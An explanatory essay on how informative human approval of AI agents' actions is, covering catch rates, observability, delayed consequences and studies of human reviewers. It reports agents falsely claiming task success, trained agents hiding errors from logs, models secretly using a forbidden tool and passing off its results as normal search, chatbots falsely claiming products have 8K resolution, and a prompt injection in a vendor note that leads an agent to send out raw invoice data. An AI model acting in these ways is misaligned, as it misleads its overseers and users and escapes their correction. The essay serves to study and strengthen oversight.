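# When human approval of an AI's actions tells you something, and when it does not

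## What an approval step is for and what makes it informative

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or making payments. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents, which are built to pursue goals by acting, with earlier systems, which only answered, prepared information or asked permission at each step. Most agents still ask permission at some steps, and the software around the agent holds the action back until a person, the approver, says yes or no.

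An approver's answer can cover a single action, a plan or a whole class of actions. Under per-action approval, the approver says yes or no to each action before it runs. Under plan approval, the approver answers once for a described plan before any of it runs. Under a standing rule, someone decides in advance to allow, forbid or ask about a class of actions, and a person reviews an individual case only when the rule requires it.

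An approval is informative about an action if the reviewer is clearly more likely to approve a good action than a bad one. If the reviewer is about as likely to approve either, the approval is a rubber stamp, even though it looks the same in the log.

Take an office agent at a small software company. Over one working day it asks for approval of six actions.

| The agent asks to | A fact that would make this an action to refuse |
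|---|---|
| clear old build files with a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) | the folder also holds files that nobody can regenerate |
| email a client | the message promises a delivery date that the team cannot meet |
| pay a new supplier $8,000 | the bank account belongs to someone else |
| merge a 600-line code change that passes its tests into the company's product | the change breaks something the tests do not cover |
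| change a pricing rule | customers leave over the following months |
| delete customer records | some of the records belong to active customers |

Some of the facts on the right are in the request, where a careful reader can find them. Others are not, and one of those does not exist yet.

### How a request reaches the approver

An agent acts through tools, which are small programs that do things like send an email or run a shell command. The language model inside the agent writes the name of a tool and its inputs, and the surrounding software determines what happens next. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a framework for personal agents with a typical approval sequence. When the agent tries to use a tool that needs consent, execution pauses and the request goes to the user. Work resumes once the user has answered, however long that takes. The framework keeps these permission requests separate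 from ordinary questions, which the agent asks when it lacks information it needs for the next step. If the agent asks which of two addresses is the client's, for example, the user's answer doesn't authorise any action.

Software often sorts an agent's actions before asking a person to approve any of them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends first applying rules that forbid actions, which override everything else, then applying rules that allow low-risk actions, and sending whatever remains to a person. The sorting depends on whether anyone can undo the action and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. The approver therefore sees only the actions that the rules didn't settle, which may contain a much higher share of bad actions than the agent's work as a whole.

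*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 pause for a person's approval while the agent works. The trigger varies. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks about every action in its default mode. OpenAI's coding agent Codex lets actions run freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the damage they can do, and asks only when an action would reach outside it. Other systems compare the action with a list of dangerous patterns, or ask when the estimated risk passes a threshold. Microsoft's Agent Framework lets the agent itself call for a person when its confidence is low.

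The approver then sees anything from a bare "Allow this action?" to the raw command, a diff (a line-by-line comparison of the old and new versions of a file) or a written plan. Wang and colleagues noticed that file edits and plans come with the most detailed displays, while requests to run a single command, which people see most often, come with the least information. For the build files, the approver may see one line naming a folder. A programmer who knows what else is in the folder can judge that line, but an office manager probably cannot.

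An approval step must at least let the approver answer yes or no. Many systems add "always allow", which turns a single answer into a standing rule and widens what the agent may do without asking. Some let the approver edit the action before it runs, or attach a comment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that tools let people distinguish between denying one action and ruling out an entire approach, which a plain no doesn't do. Without that distinction, if the approver refuses a deletion command, the agent may attempt the same deletion another way.

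Products also combine several forms of control in tiers. OpenAI's Operator, an agent for using websites, has the user confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch actively while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks altogether. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offer both simple confirmation and a handover in which a person takes back control and can change the details of the action or add context the agent lacked. Confirmation matters most for the six actions above, because watching requires the user to notice trouble unprompted and refusal leaves nothing to approve.

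### Four jobs an approval can do

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price observe that policymakers who call for a "human in the loop" rarely say what the human is there to do. The paper lists nine possible roles, including correcting errors, slowing down a fast process and preserving someone's job. Four roles matter most when a human approves an agent's actions.

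The obvious purpose of an approval step is to filter out bad actions. Crootof and colleagues give a case that shows both the value and the limits of a human filter. Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system, MIDAS, to accuse people of benefit fraud. A later audit found that 93 percent of the accusations made with no human involvement were wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, 44 percent were still wrong. If the two sets of cases were otherwise alike, the reviewers removed most of the false accusations.

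An approval can also grant permission that only the approver can grant. Some actions are wrong without that permission, however sensible they are. Hurd (2009), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, writes that people can remove what had barred others from acting "with but a nod". The $8,000 belongs to the company, so the agent may not spend it merely because the purchase is a good one. On the legal side, *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that an agent may act within someone's account only with the account holder's continuing authorisation, which should be explicit, specific to the task and revocable at any time. It lists actions that call for separate confirmation, including irreversible transfers of money, deletion of important data and messages that materially affect third parties. The payment and the customer records fall under this list, and the client email may too.

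Payment systems have begun to encode this kind of permission. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which records the user's authorisation as a signed mandate and ties it to the contents of the transaction with a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the contents change. The mandate is good evidence that the user authorised this payment and no other, but it is no evidence that the supplier is genuine.

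Approvals may also supply a training signal. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they often evaluate deployed agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes what could happen when that feedback comes from a tired approver. The approver accepts a rationale because it reads fluently, and the developer counts the acceptance as a success. Further training then favours confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make it easier to give the next approval without looking. This loop could arise without anyone intending it, but it is a hypothesis that the paper has not tested in a deployed agent.

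The last purpose of an approval step is to assign responsibility by recording who approved the action. Baum and colleagues make a reasonable case that whoever sets an agent's rules in advance should answer for what it does regardless of fault, because that person had the earlier opportunity to take precautions. A less defensible use of approval, familiar from other industries, is to shift blame onto a human. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for a human who takes the blame, sometimes without any real power over the outcome, and "moral crumple zone" for one whose blame protects the system and the people who built it. The way people ordinarily judge blame may contribute to this. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) reports that when a human and an AI share responsibility for a morally charged mistake, people shift it onto the human.

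These jobs need different things from the approver. Crootof and colleagues point out that a person must be able to change the result in order to correct errors. Justifying a decision to others requires insight into how it was made but no power to alter it. Absorbing liability may require only being present. So an approval can do one job and fail at another. Suppose the finance director approves the $8,000 and the account turns out to belong to a fraudster. The director had the authority to spend the money, and everyone knows who approved the payment, but the approval filtered nothing, and if the developer trains on it, the AI learns that requests like this one are fine. Now suppose a junior engineer reviews the deletion of customer records and notices that half of them belong to active customers. The engineer filtered this request very well, but if the engineer had found nothing wrong, approval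 from someone with no authority over those records would not have permitted anyone to delete them.

An approver's signature largely settles whether an action was permitted and who is responsible for it, but only measurement can show whether the approver filters out bad actions.

### Catch rate, false refusals and the share of bad requests

Three quantities describe the filter:

- p, the share of requests that ought to be refused;
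- c, the catch rate, which is the share of those bad requests that the approver does refuse;
- f, the false-refusal rate, which is the share of acceptable requests that the approver refuses.

Out of N requests, pN are bad, and the approver lets through a share 1 − c of them. That makes p(1 − c)N bad actions approved. The other (1 − p)N requests are acceptable, and the approver lets through a share 1 − f of those, which makes (1 − p)(1 − f)N. The N cancels, and the share of bad actions among those approved is

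p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

It helps to put the same thing in odds, meaning the number of bad actions for each acceptable one. Before the approver looks, the odds are p/(1 − p). Among approved actions they are p(1 − c) / [(1 − p)(1 − f)]. Dividing the second by the first leaves

(1 − c)/(1 − f),

which is the factor by which an approval changes the odds that an action is bad. A factor near 0 means that the yes is strong evidence the action is fine. A factor of 1 means that it is no evidence at all. Conveniently, p has dropped out, so the factor describes the approver's discrimination even when nobody knows how many bad requests there are.

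Here are three approvers, each facing 10,000 requests of which 1 percent, or 100, are bad.

| Approver | c | f | Bad actions approved | Acceptable actions approved | Bad share among approved | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 90% | 5% | 10 | 9,405 | 0.11% | × 0.105 |
| Inattentive | 10% | 2% | 90 | 9,702 | 0.92% | × 0.918 |
| Arbitrary | 30% | 30% | 70 | 6,930 | 1.00% | × 1 |

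The attentive approver cuts the bad share from 1 percent to about 0.11 percent. The inattentive one cuts it only to about 0.92 percent, which is hardly worth the interruption. Yet the first approves about 94 percent of all requests and the second about 98 percent, so a manager who knew only their approval rates would have trouble telling them apart. The attentive approver might even look worse, having refused 495 acceptable actions to catch 90 bad ones, but even a good filter refuses mostly acceptable actions when bad requests are rare.

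The arbitrary approver turns down 3,000 requests, but because c equals f, the share of bad actions among those approved is the same as before. Fewer bad actions run, 70 instead of 100, but useful work falls in the same proportion, and the company could have had that result by switching the agent off for 30 percent of the day. This approval is uninformative however often the approver refuses. If f exceeds c, as might happen when an attacker has made the bad requests look more ordinary than the honest ones, approval raises the odds that the action is bad.

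The same distinction appears in signal detection theory, the branch of psychology about telling signals from noise. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the theory to AI systems that review other AI systems' recommendations. It separates sensitivity, how different flawed and sound work look to the reviewer, from the criterion, how much evidence of a problem the reviewer needs before rejecting. An approver whose boss has told her to be more careful may only have lowered her criterion. She then refuses more actions, both good and bad, so c and f rise together. For any particular approval, it is useful to ask whether the approver would have refused if the action had been bad. Baum and colleagues discuss a related test from the philosophy of human control over machines, in which a system "tracks" a reason only if its behaviour would change when the reason changed.

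Real figures for both rates are scarce, but *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports them. In the study, 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 actions proposed by an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55.0 percent of the unsafe requests and 91.7 percent of the benign ones, so c was 45 percent and f about 8 percent. With the best of the four interfaces tested, they approved 24.2 percent and 85.8 percent, so c was about 76 percent and f about 14 percent. The researchers paired the two rates because an interface can cut unsafe approvals simply by making people reject everything.

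By the formula, approval through the conventional prompt multiplies the odds that an action is bad by 0.60, and approval through the best interface multiplies them by 0.28. At p = 1 percent, about 0.60 percent of approved actions would be bad with the conventional prompt and 0.28 percent with the best interface. Approval is informative in both cases, but only modestly with the conventional prompt. Both percentages are probably too low, because half the requests in the experiment were bad, and people who see bad requests that often have good reason to look for them. An office worker who sees one bad request in a hundred has much less reason to look.

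A catch rate is harder to interpret without knowing how often people also refuse legitimate actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who approved actions one at a time let through 96 of the 238 overreaching actions (those that went beyond what the user had asked for) in their permission prompts, so c was about 60 percent. If they had also refused 60 percent of the legitimate actions, their approvals would have been uninformative. They evidently did not, because completion of the actions that the task required stayed high.

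The formula gives every action equal weight, so wrongly approving the deletion of customer records counts the same as wrongly approving a clumsy email. The catch rate c also depends on the approver and the kind of fault. If half of the bad requests are emails and half are code changes, and an approver catches 90 percent of the bad emails but 10 percent of the bad code changes, her overall catch rate of 50 percent doesn't show how well she checks either kind.

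### What decides whether the approver can tell

The same person might catch bad emails and miss bad code, partly because of how many requests compete for her attention and partly because of three features of the task.

Observability is the degree to which the approver can see, when deciding, the facts that determine whether an action is acceptable. Hossain and colleagues give an example where the approver cannot see them. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all in order. The action is forbidden because of where the file's contents came from, which the request does not show. The new supplier's $8,000 request has the same problem, since the approver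 sees a name, an amount and an account number but not who owns the account. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, likewise treats monitoring as a search for cues and considers whether the people monitoring can detect the relevant ones. Opacity, the lack of observability, also covers facts that the approver can see on the screen but cannot understand, like the shell command shown to the office manager.

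Delay is the time between an action and the consequences by which someone should judge it. The pricing rule may be a single line, every word of which the approver can see and understand, but its effect on customers will emerge over months, so the approver is making a forecast. Delay also makes it harder to learn from experience. A person who learns within seconds that she has approved a bad command can do better next time, whereas a person who approves pricing rules may have approved ten more before the first one shows its results, and by then other things have changed too. Baum and colleagues raise a harder version of the problem, in which each action is minor and the harm becomes visible only afterwards, in the accumulated pattern.

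Verification asymmetry is the difference between the effort of checking a piece of work and the effort of producing it. Approval works best when checking takes much less effort than producing. A reviewer can read an email to a client in a minute and see any promise it makes. An agent can write the 600-line code change in minutes, but a reviewer who wants to be sure of it may have to work out what every part does and how it interacts with code outside the change. That can take about as long as writing the change by hand. Few people do this many times a day, so they look for signs of quality instead. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers overseeing coding agents assume that code which passes its tests is correct. This shortcut often works well enough, but it fails on a silent defect, an error that leaves every visible sign of success in place. The tests pass even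 though the change is broken, so a reviewer who relies on them approves it.

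## Find out what the approver can see

You can judge whether an approval can stop a bad action by writing down the fact that would make the action unacceptable, then working out where the approver could learn it. The fact may be in the request, in words or code that this approver understands. The approver may be able to learn it with one check, such as opening a file, running an example or phoning someone. Or it may be out of reach, because the approver has no access to it, could not understand it or would have to wait months for it to exist.

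The fact has to be specific. "The change breaks something the tests do not cover" gives the reviewer of the 600-line code change nothing to look for. Suppose the change rewrites the code that calculates customers' bills, and the worry is that it ignores refunds. The request shows the diff and a note that every test passed. A programmer who reads the diff closely might find the faulty line. Anyone who can run the new code could find the fault faster by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing whether the balance comes to zero. A manager who gets the request on a phone can do neither. If the worry is instead that a customer's accounting software relies on the old billing format, even the programmer can't check, because that software isn't in the diff.

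Several of the office agent's other requests depend on a fact the approver could learn with one check. The email shows the promised date, but only the team knows whether it can meet that date. Calling the supplier on a number that did not come from the invoice would help establish who owns the bank account. A database query would show which customer records are active. An approver who skips these checks can refuse only requests that look odd, and a competent fraudster's invoice doesn't look odd.

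Sometimes an approver needs to see how the agent did the work to catch a mistake. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used a single fly to represent the whole group, when it should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin, and the researchers found the mistake only when they went back through the agent's steps.

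Passi and Singh name four conditions for overseeing an agent: knowledge of what it can and cannot do, observation of what it is doing, control over how it works, and timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three. In the systems they observed, builders mostly provided intervention and some control but neglected knowledge and observation. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. An approve button under a bare command likewise lets the approver intervene but gives them little knowledge of what the agent can do or view of what it is doing.

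### Code that passes its tests and is still wrong

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) put 36 people in roughly the position of the engineer who reviews the code merge. Each participant completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a silent defect and one that failed visibly. The solutions with silent defects passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before handing in their work. When a solution failed visibly, a comment beside the failed checks named the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own inputs and question the agent, so they needed at most one further check to find any silent defect.

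They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. The rate depended heavily on the task.

| Task | What the code did wrong | What would have exposed it | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | joined back-to-back classes into one | two classes that share an exact boundary | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | dropped members from their second class | one member checked into two classes | 3 of 12 |
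| Report each machine's status | kept the first reading listed, not the latest | two readings in the wrong order | 4 of 12 |
| Order a waiting list | kept a member's first listed request, not the earliest | an earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | the same tag in two spellings | 6 of 12 |
| Total up members' charges | ignored refunds | a charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

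An approver only has to refuse a bad change, and participants did slightly better by that standard. They recognised 30 defects from evidence they had produced and fixed two more in other ways, for a catch rate of about 45 percent.

Participants did something beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness explains little of this. But in many of those cases they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its code, and neither would necessarily expose the fault. In 40 cases they examined a risk that came from the task's own requirements, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that revealed the defect. They misread that evidence in five cases, saw the defect but failed to repair it in four, and repaired it in the other 26. Without such evidence, they repaired the defect in only 2 of 36 cases. Part of this gap must come from differences in skill, since better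 programmers both design better tests and make better repairs. Even so, in most of the failures participants had no evidence in front of them that revealed the defect.

The participants' confidence gave almost no warning that they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 misses (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was 4.08 on the class-times task, which one person in twelve got right. Time was a better sign, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Programming skill also helped. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

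Seeing a failure made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence that alertness fades quickly and does not measure how quickly. The effect of feedback may last longer. Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 percent to 51 percent. They did not check more often in the second round, but more of their checks tested something the task required. Practice could account for some of that improvement.

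The easiest way to improve an approval request is to include the result of a check that would reveal a defect. The tests pass with every silent defect in the table, so "All tests passed" doesn't help the approver catch one. If the request shows "Charge of $50, refund of $50, balance $50", an office manager could see that the balance is wrong and refuse.

Someone still has to know which check to run. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether other AI models can help. They altered software in 500 places so that it departed from its documentation but still passed all its existing tests. In one example, a scoring program that should have required exact matches accepted answers with a similar meaning. Eight models looked for these changes and found only some of them. They usually did better when the researchers first organised the code and documents into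 linked pieces of evidence. A monitor like this can make a fact that was out of reach easy to check by pointing the approver to the relevant line, but the approver can't rely on it to rule out other changes.

### More detail and better displays

Instead of a bare request, a system can show the approver a full record, or trace, of everything the agent did, but traces get long very quickly. Passi and Singh cite a case in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

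*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in an agent's record of its work. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that displays its plan, a description of each action, and screenshots.

In the first study, participants worked with the agent on several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve finished attempts were wrong. The most common mistake was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three participants noticed. In a food order, one participant believed the agent's log, which said three items were in the cart, although the browser showed two. In each of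 these cases the information was on the screen, but there was so much other text that it was hard to find.

The second study replaced the long trace with three kinds of summary and asked people whether a finished answer was right. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a cited text linked each claim to a screenshot, and a specification listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Participants identified 39 percent of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 percent with the cited text and 65 percent with the specification. Each summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. The participants' explanations are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes a reasonable process easy to see, but it does not show that the agent misread a page at one of the steps.

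For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace, linked each requirement to the text and screenshots behind it, and compared the result with the ordinary display. People who spotted an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, down from 271. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9 to 77.1 percent, a difference too small to mean much with twelve people. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the whole gain came from accepting two more correct answers. Their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

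The new display relied on the agent's own account, a weakness that many approval screens share. If the trace wrongly recorded that the agent had met a requirement, the screen showed a green tick. None of the displays revealed much about what the agent had not done, such as a better source it never opened. One participant said he could check whether particular facts were right but not whether the search had been complete. An approver cannot spot a missing search unless someone lists what the agent should have looked at.

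### Supervision on manipulative websites

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports better results for human supervision. Dark patterns are interface designs that manipulate users, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. The researchers built 16 websites with one dark pattern each. Twenty-two people did half of the tasks themselves and watched a recording of OpenAI's Operator doing the other half. They could let the recording run, which counted as approval, or stop the task.

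The paper reports that people were less likely to fall for the manipulation under supervision in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its table shows that supervised runs did better in ten, tied at 100 percent in four and did worse in two. The comparison is with people working alone, so it does not measure what a supervisor adds to the agent.

Supervision helped most when the problem was visible on the page the agent was using. When a site slipped an extra item into the shopping cart, 70 percent of people working alone avoided buying it, and all of the supervisors did. With the ticked box, avoidance rose from 33 percent among people working alone to 80 percent among supervisors. It rose only from 20 to 33 percent when the page disguised relevant information as unimportant, and fell from 40 to 25 percent when a site misled users into thinking they had to register. Many people regard registration as normal,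 so they had no reason to object when the agent created an account.

The agent probably deserves some of the credit. In an earlier phase, the researchers ran Operator on the same sites without a supervisor. It avoided eleven of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. People supervising it avoided those eleven at rates of 91 to 100 percent, and the other five at rates of 25 to 82 percent. If the recordings resembled the earlier runs, the human decision mattered most in the cases where people did worst.

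Supervisors also tended to stop a task whenever the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. This protected them from manipulations they never identified. It may also have stopped a lot of harmless work, but the study cannot show how much, because every site contained a trap. Watching the agent narrowed their attention too. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one participant said of the products on a page.

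### The agent's own report

Approvers often rely on the agent's summary of what it has done, especially when a request builds on earlier steps. For example, an agent might write, "I have backed up the customer records and am ready to delete the originals." The decision depends on whether the backup worked, and the approver has only the agent's claim that it did.

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) measured how far an agent's own reports of success can be trusted. The agent attempted 361 tasks from OSWorld, a standard set of jobs on a desktop computer, and scored 82.9 against a human reference of 72.4. It failed to complete 71 tasks in full. In 64 of those failures, the agent ended by claiming success, and in 61 of the 64 it mentioned no obstacle. Of the other seven, six ran out of steps and one was stopped by a content filter. The agent had a command for declaring failure but never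 used it in about 9,100 calls.

The agent's claims of success told a listener almost nothing new. Of its 331 claims, 267 (80.7 percent) were true, but the agent fully solved 80.3 percent of all the tasks. The formula for approvals gives the same result. The agent withheld its claim in 7 of 71 failures and in 23 of 290 successes, so a claim multiplied the odds of failure by 0.98. The researchers also tried a weaker open model, whose claims carried more information, but more than half of them were false.

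Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception. The agent was often more candid in its working notes than in its conclusion. During one task that it later marked as done, it wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles." Remarks about changing approach or being stuck appeared in 83 percent of failed runs and 45 percent of successful ones, partly because failed runs were longer. The researchers built an alarm from these remarks and other traces of the agent's behaviour, such as repeated screens and the amount of text it produced. The alarm caught 42 percent of failures during the run and went off falsely in under 7 percent of successful runs, which makes it a modest filter but a much better one than the agent's closing statement.

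The approver should get the backup's file size and the result of a trial restore, both recorded by the software around the agent. If the request contains only the agent's statement, the approver still needs at least one more check to learn the fact that should decide the approval.

### Training on the ratings of people who see part of the work

What the approver can see also affects how future agents behave, if the developer trains them on approvals or ratings. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out the consequences mathematically for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of an AI's behaviour and training strengthens whatever they prefer. Earlier theory assumed that those people see everything that happened.

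In their model, each run of the agent has a true value G to the rater. The rater sees only an observation of the run, such as a log file, forms a belief about which runs could have produced it, and averages G over those runs. This average is the rated value, G_obs. The rater is otherwise ideal and tends to prefer the run with the higher rated value. Even with unlimited comparisons, training produces the agent with the highest average G_obs, which may not be the agent with the highest average G.

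Their main example is an agent that installs two pieces of software. The first installation succeeds. The second works half the time, and the agent can run it normally, run it with error messages switched off, or skip it. A run is worth 11 if both installations succeed, 1 if the agent skips the second, −4 if the second fails and the log shows it, and −5 if it fails and the agent has hidden the error. A hidden failure and a skipped installation leave identical logs. If the rater thinks the two explanations are equally likely, they rate that log at −2, halfway between 1 and −5.

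| What the agent does | True average value | Rated average value |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and logs errors | ½(11) + ½(−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | ½(11) + ½(−5) = 3.0 | ½(11) + ½(−2) = 4.5 |
| Skips the second installation | 1 | −2 |

Hiding errors gets the best rating even though it is worse for the user. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the trained agent gets a higher rating than the truly best agent and, on average, makes the rater overestimate its work by more. Even a fairly suspicious rater doesn't prevent this, because with these numbers honest logging gets the higher rating only if the rater is more than 83 percent sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. Suspicion also makes the rater undervalue good work, since an agent that skipped the installation for good reasons gets −2 for work worth 1.

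The opposite failure, overjustification, occurs when an agent gives up real value to look as good as it is. For example, suppose a different installation prints nothing when it succeeds, and again works half the time. Success is worth 6, or 5 if the agent also produces a long log that the user doesn't want. Failure is worth 0, and skipping the installation is worth 1. Working quietly has a true average value of 3, against 2.5 with the long log. But if the rater believes that silence means success only 10 percent of the time, the quiet agent's rating is 0.75 and the verbose agent's is 2.5, so training favours the long log. If the rater assumes success 90 percent of the time, the best-rated choice is to skip the installation and say nothing.

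Lang and colleagues prove that, if the same events always produce the same observation, one of the two failures must appear whenever the best-rated agent is not truly the best and the truly best agent does not get the top rating. For any agent, the average rated value minus the average true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. This difference must be larger for the best-rated agent than for the truly best one, because the best-rated agent has a higher rated value and a lower true value. So either its overestimate is larger, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimate is smaller and its true value is lower, which is overjustification.

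A developer might try to correct for what raters cannot see by modelling what they see and believe. In four small simulations, giving the training system an exact model of this led to the best behaviour in three, though the researchers attributed one of those results to luck. In the fourth, the ratings could not show how much the rater minded the agent switching off error messages, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not they were switched off.

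These examples are tiny and their raters are simulated, but later experiments with language models point the same way. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on human feedback raised the rate of deceptive claims by the model Llama-3-8b from 20.9 to 84.5 percent where the truth was unknown, and from 11.8 to 67.9 percent where it was unfavourable. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied hidden actions rather than claims. They trained three small models to answer questions by searching, and made available a forbidden tool that gave access to the correct answers. Before training, the models used the tool in under 1 percent of cases. After ordinary training for task success, they used it in more than 99 percent, and in 5 to 15 percent of cases they presented what they found as the product of a normal search.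 The results were less uniform in a role-playing task, where the largest of the three models became less deceptive with training. The search task was close to a worst case, since the forbidden tool nearly guaranteed a reward and nothing in the training penalised its use.

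## Find out when the consequences appear and whether they can be undone

Even an approver who can see every fact in a request may have to wait to learn whether the action was a good one. How long she waits is a separate question from whether anyone can undo the action.

| | Someone can undo it | Nobody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble shows within a day | merging a code change that crashes the product on startup | deleting active customers' records when there is no backup |
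| Trouble shows after weeks or months | changing the pricing rule | paying $8,000 into a fraudster's account |

Support staff will notice the missing records the same day, when they can't open a customer's account, but the records can't be recovered. The pricing rule may drive customers away for months before anyone sees the pattern, though restoring the old rule takes a minute. The payment is hard both to catch early and to recover, since the company may not learn of the fraud until the real supplier asks for its money, and by then the fraudster has probably moved the funds.

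Some actions can be undone more fully than others. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates actions that have an exact inverse, such as creating a file, from those that can only be compensated for. A sender can't unsend a mistaken email, but can send a correction. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever must restore it can do so without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The company can reinstate the old pricing rule from its files, but customers have already acted on the new one, and those who left may not return.

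You can't tell from an action's name where the action belongs in the grid. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but Safari did not, and all three lost text from a rich-text editor. The best evidence that an undo will work is a successful test in the same set-up.

### The approver judges a forecast

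When consequences come late, the approver has to predict them, and much of the information she uses comes from the agent's own request. If the agent writes that the new pricing rule will raise revenue by 4 percent, she is mostly deciding whether to believe that.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of training an AI on judgements of this kind. Their chatbots advised simulated shoppers who needed a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot could see which of three products had it. A larger language model played the shopper, decided whether to buy, and said which of two conversations it preferred. In ordinary training, the shopper gave this preference straight after the conversation. In the hindsight version, the shopper first learned whether the purchase had the required feature.

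Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one. The results for one of the chatbots, built on the small model Llama-2-7b, were as follows.

| When the shopper gave feedback | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True value to the shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
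| After an outcome simulated by a large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own small model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A chatbot trained on immediate feedback delighted shoppers but left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. In one example, it claimed that products had 8K resolution when they did not.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with chatbots built on a newer model, Llama-3-8b. Right after the conversation, people rated the two versions almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. Once buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The average true value was −0.16 for the first chatbot and 0.43 for the second, and the regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product, was 64 percent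 for the first and 23 percent for the second. Training on immediate feedback had left people's initial ratings of that chatbot with no detectable relation to how well they had done.

A rough simulation still helped because the chatbot couldn't influence it. Flattering claims raise a shopper's expectations, but the researchers generated the simulated outcome without showing the simulator the conversation. Letting the rater see more of the consequences helps too. Liang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error that remains when a rater has seen only the early consequences. If each month counts 0.9 times as much as the month before, a rater who has seen one month could misjudge the difference between two ways of acting by up to 90 percent of the largest difference possible. After twelve months, the limit is 0.9¹², or about 28 percent.

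Shopping is an easy case for simulated hindsight because the outcome was in a table the researchers had written. No such table exists for how customers will react to a new pricing rule. Language models also played the raters during training, and simulated people are imperfect substitutes for real ones. In *TellOnce* (2026), a simulated user recovered the exact preference behind a real user's correction in about two thirds of cases. The part of the method most likely to carry over to a pricing rule is that someone other than the agent should produce the forecast. MONA, a method for training agents, also relies on an overseer's foresight.

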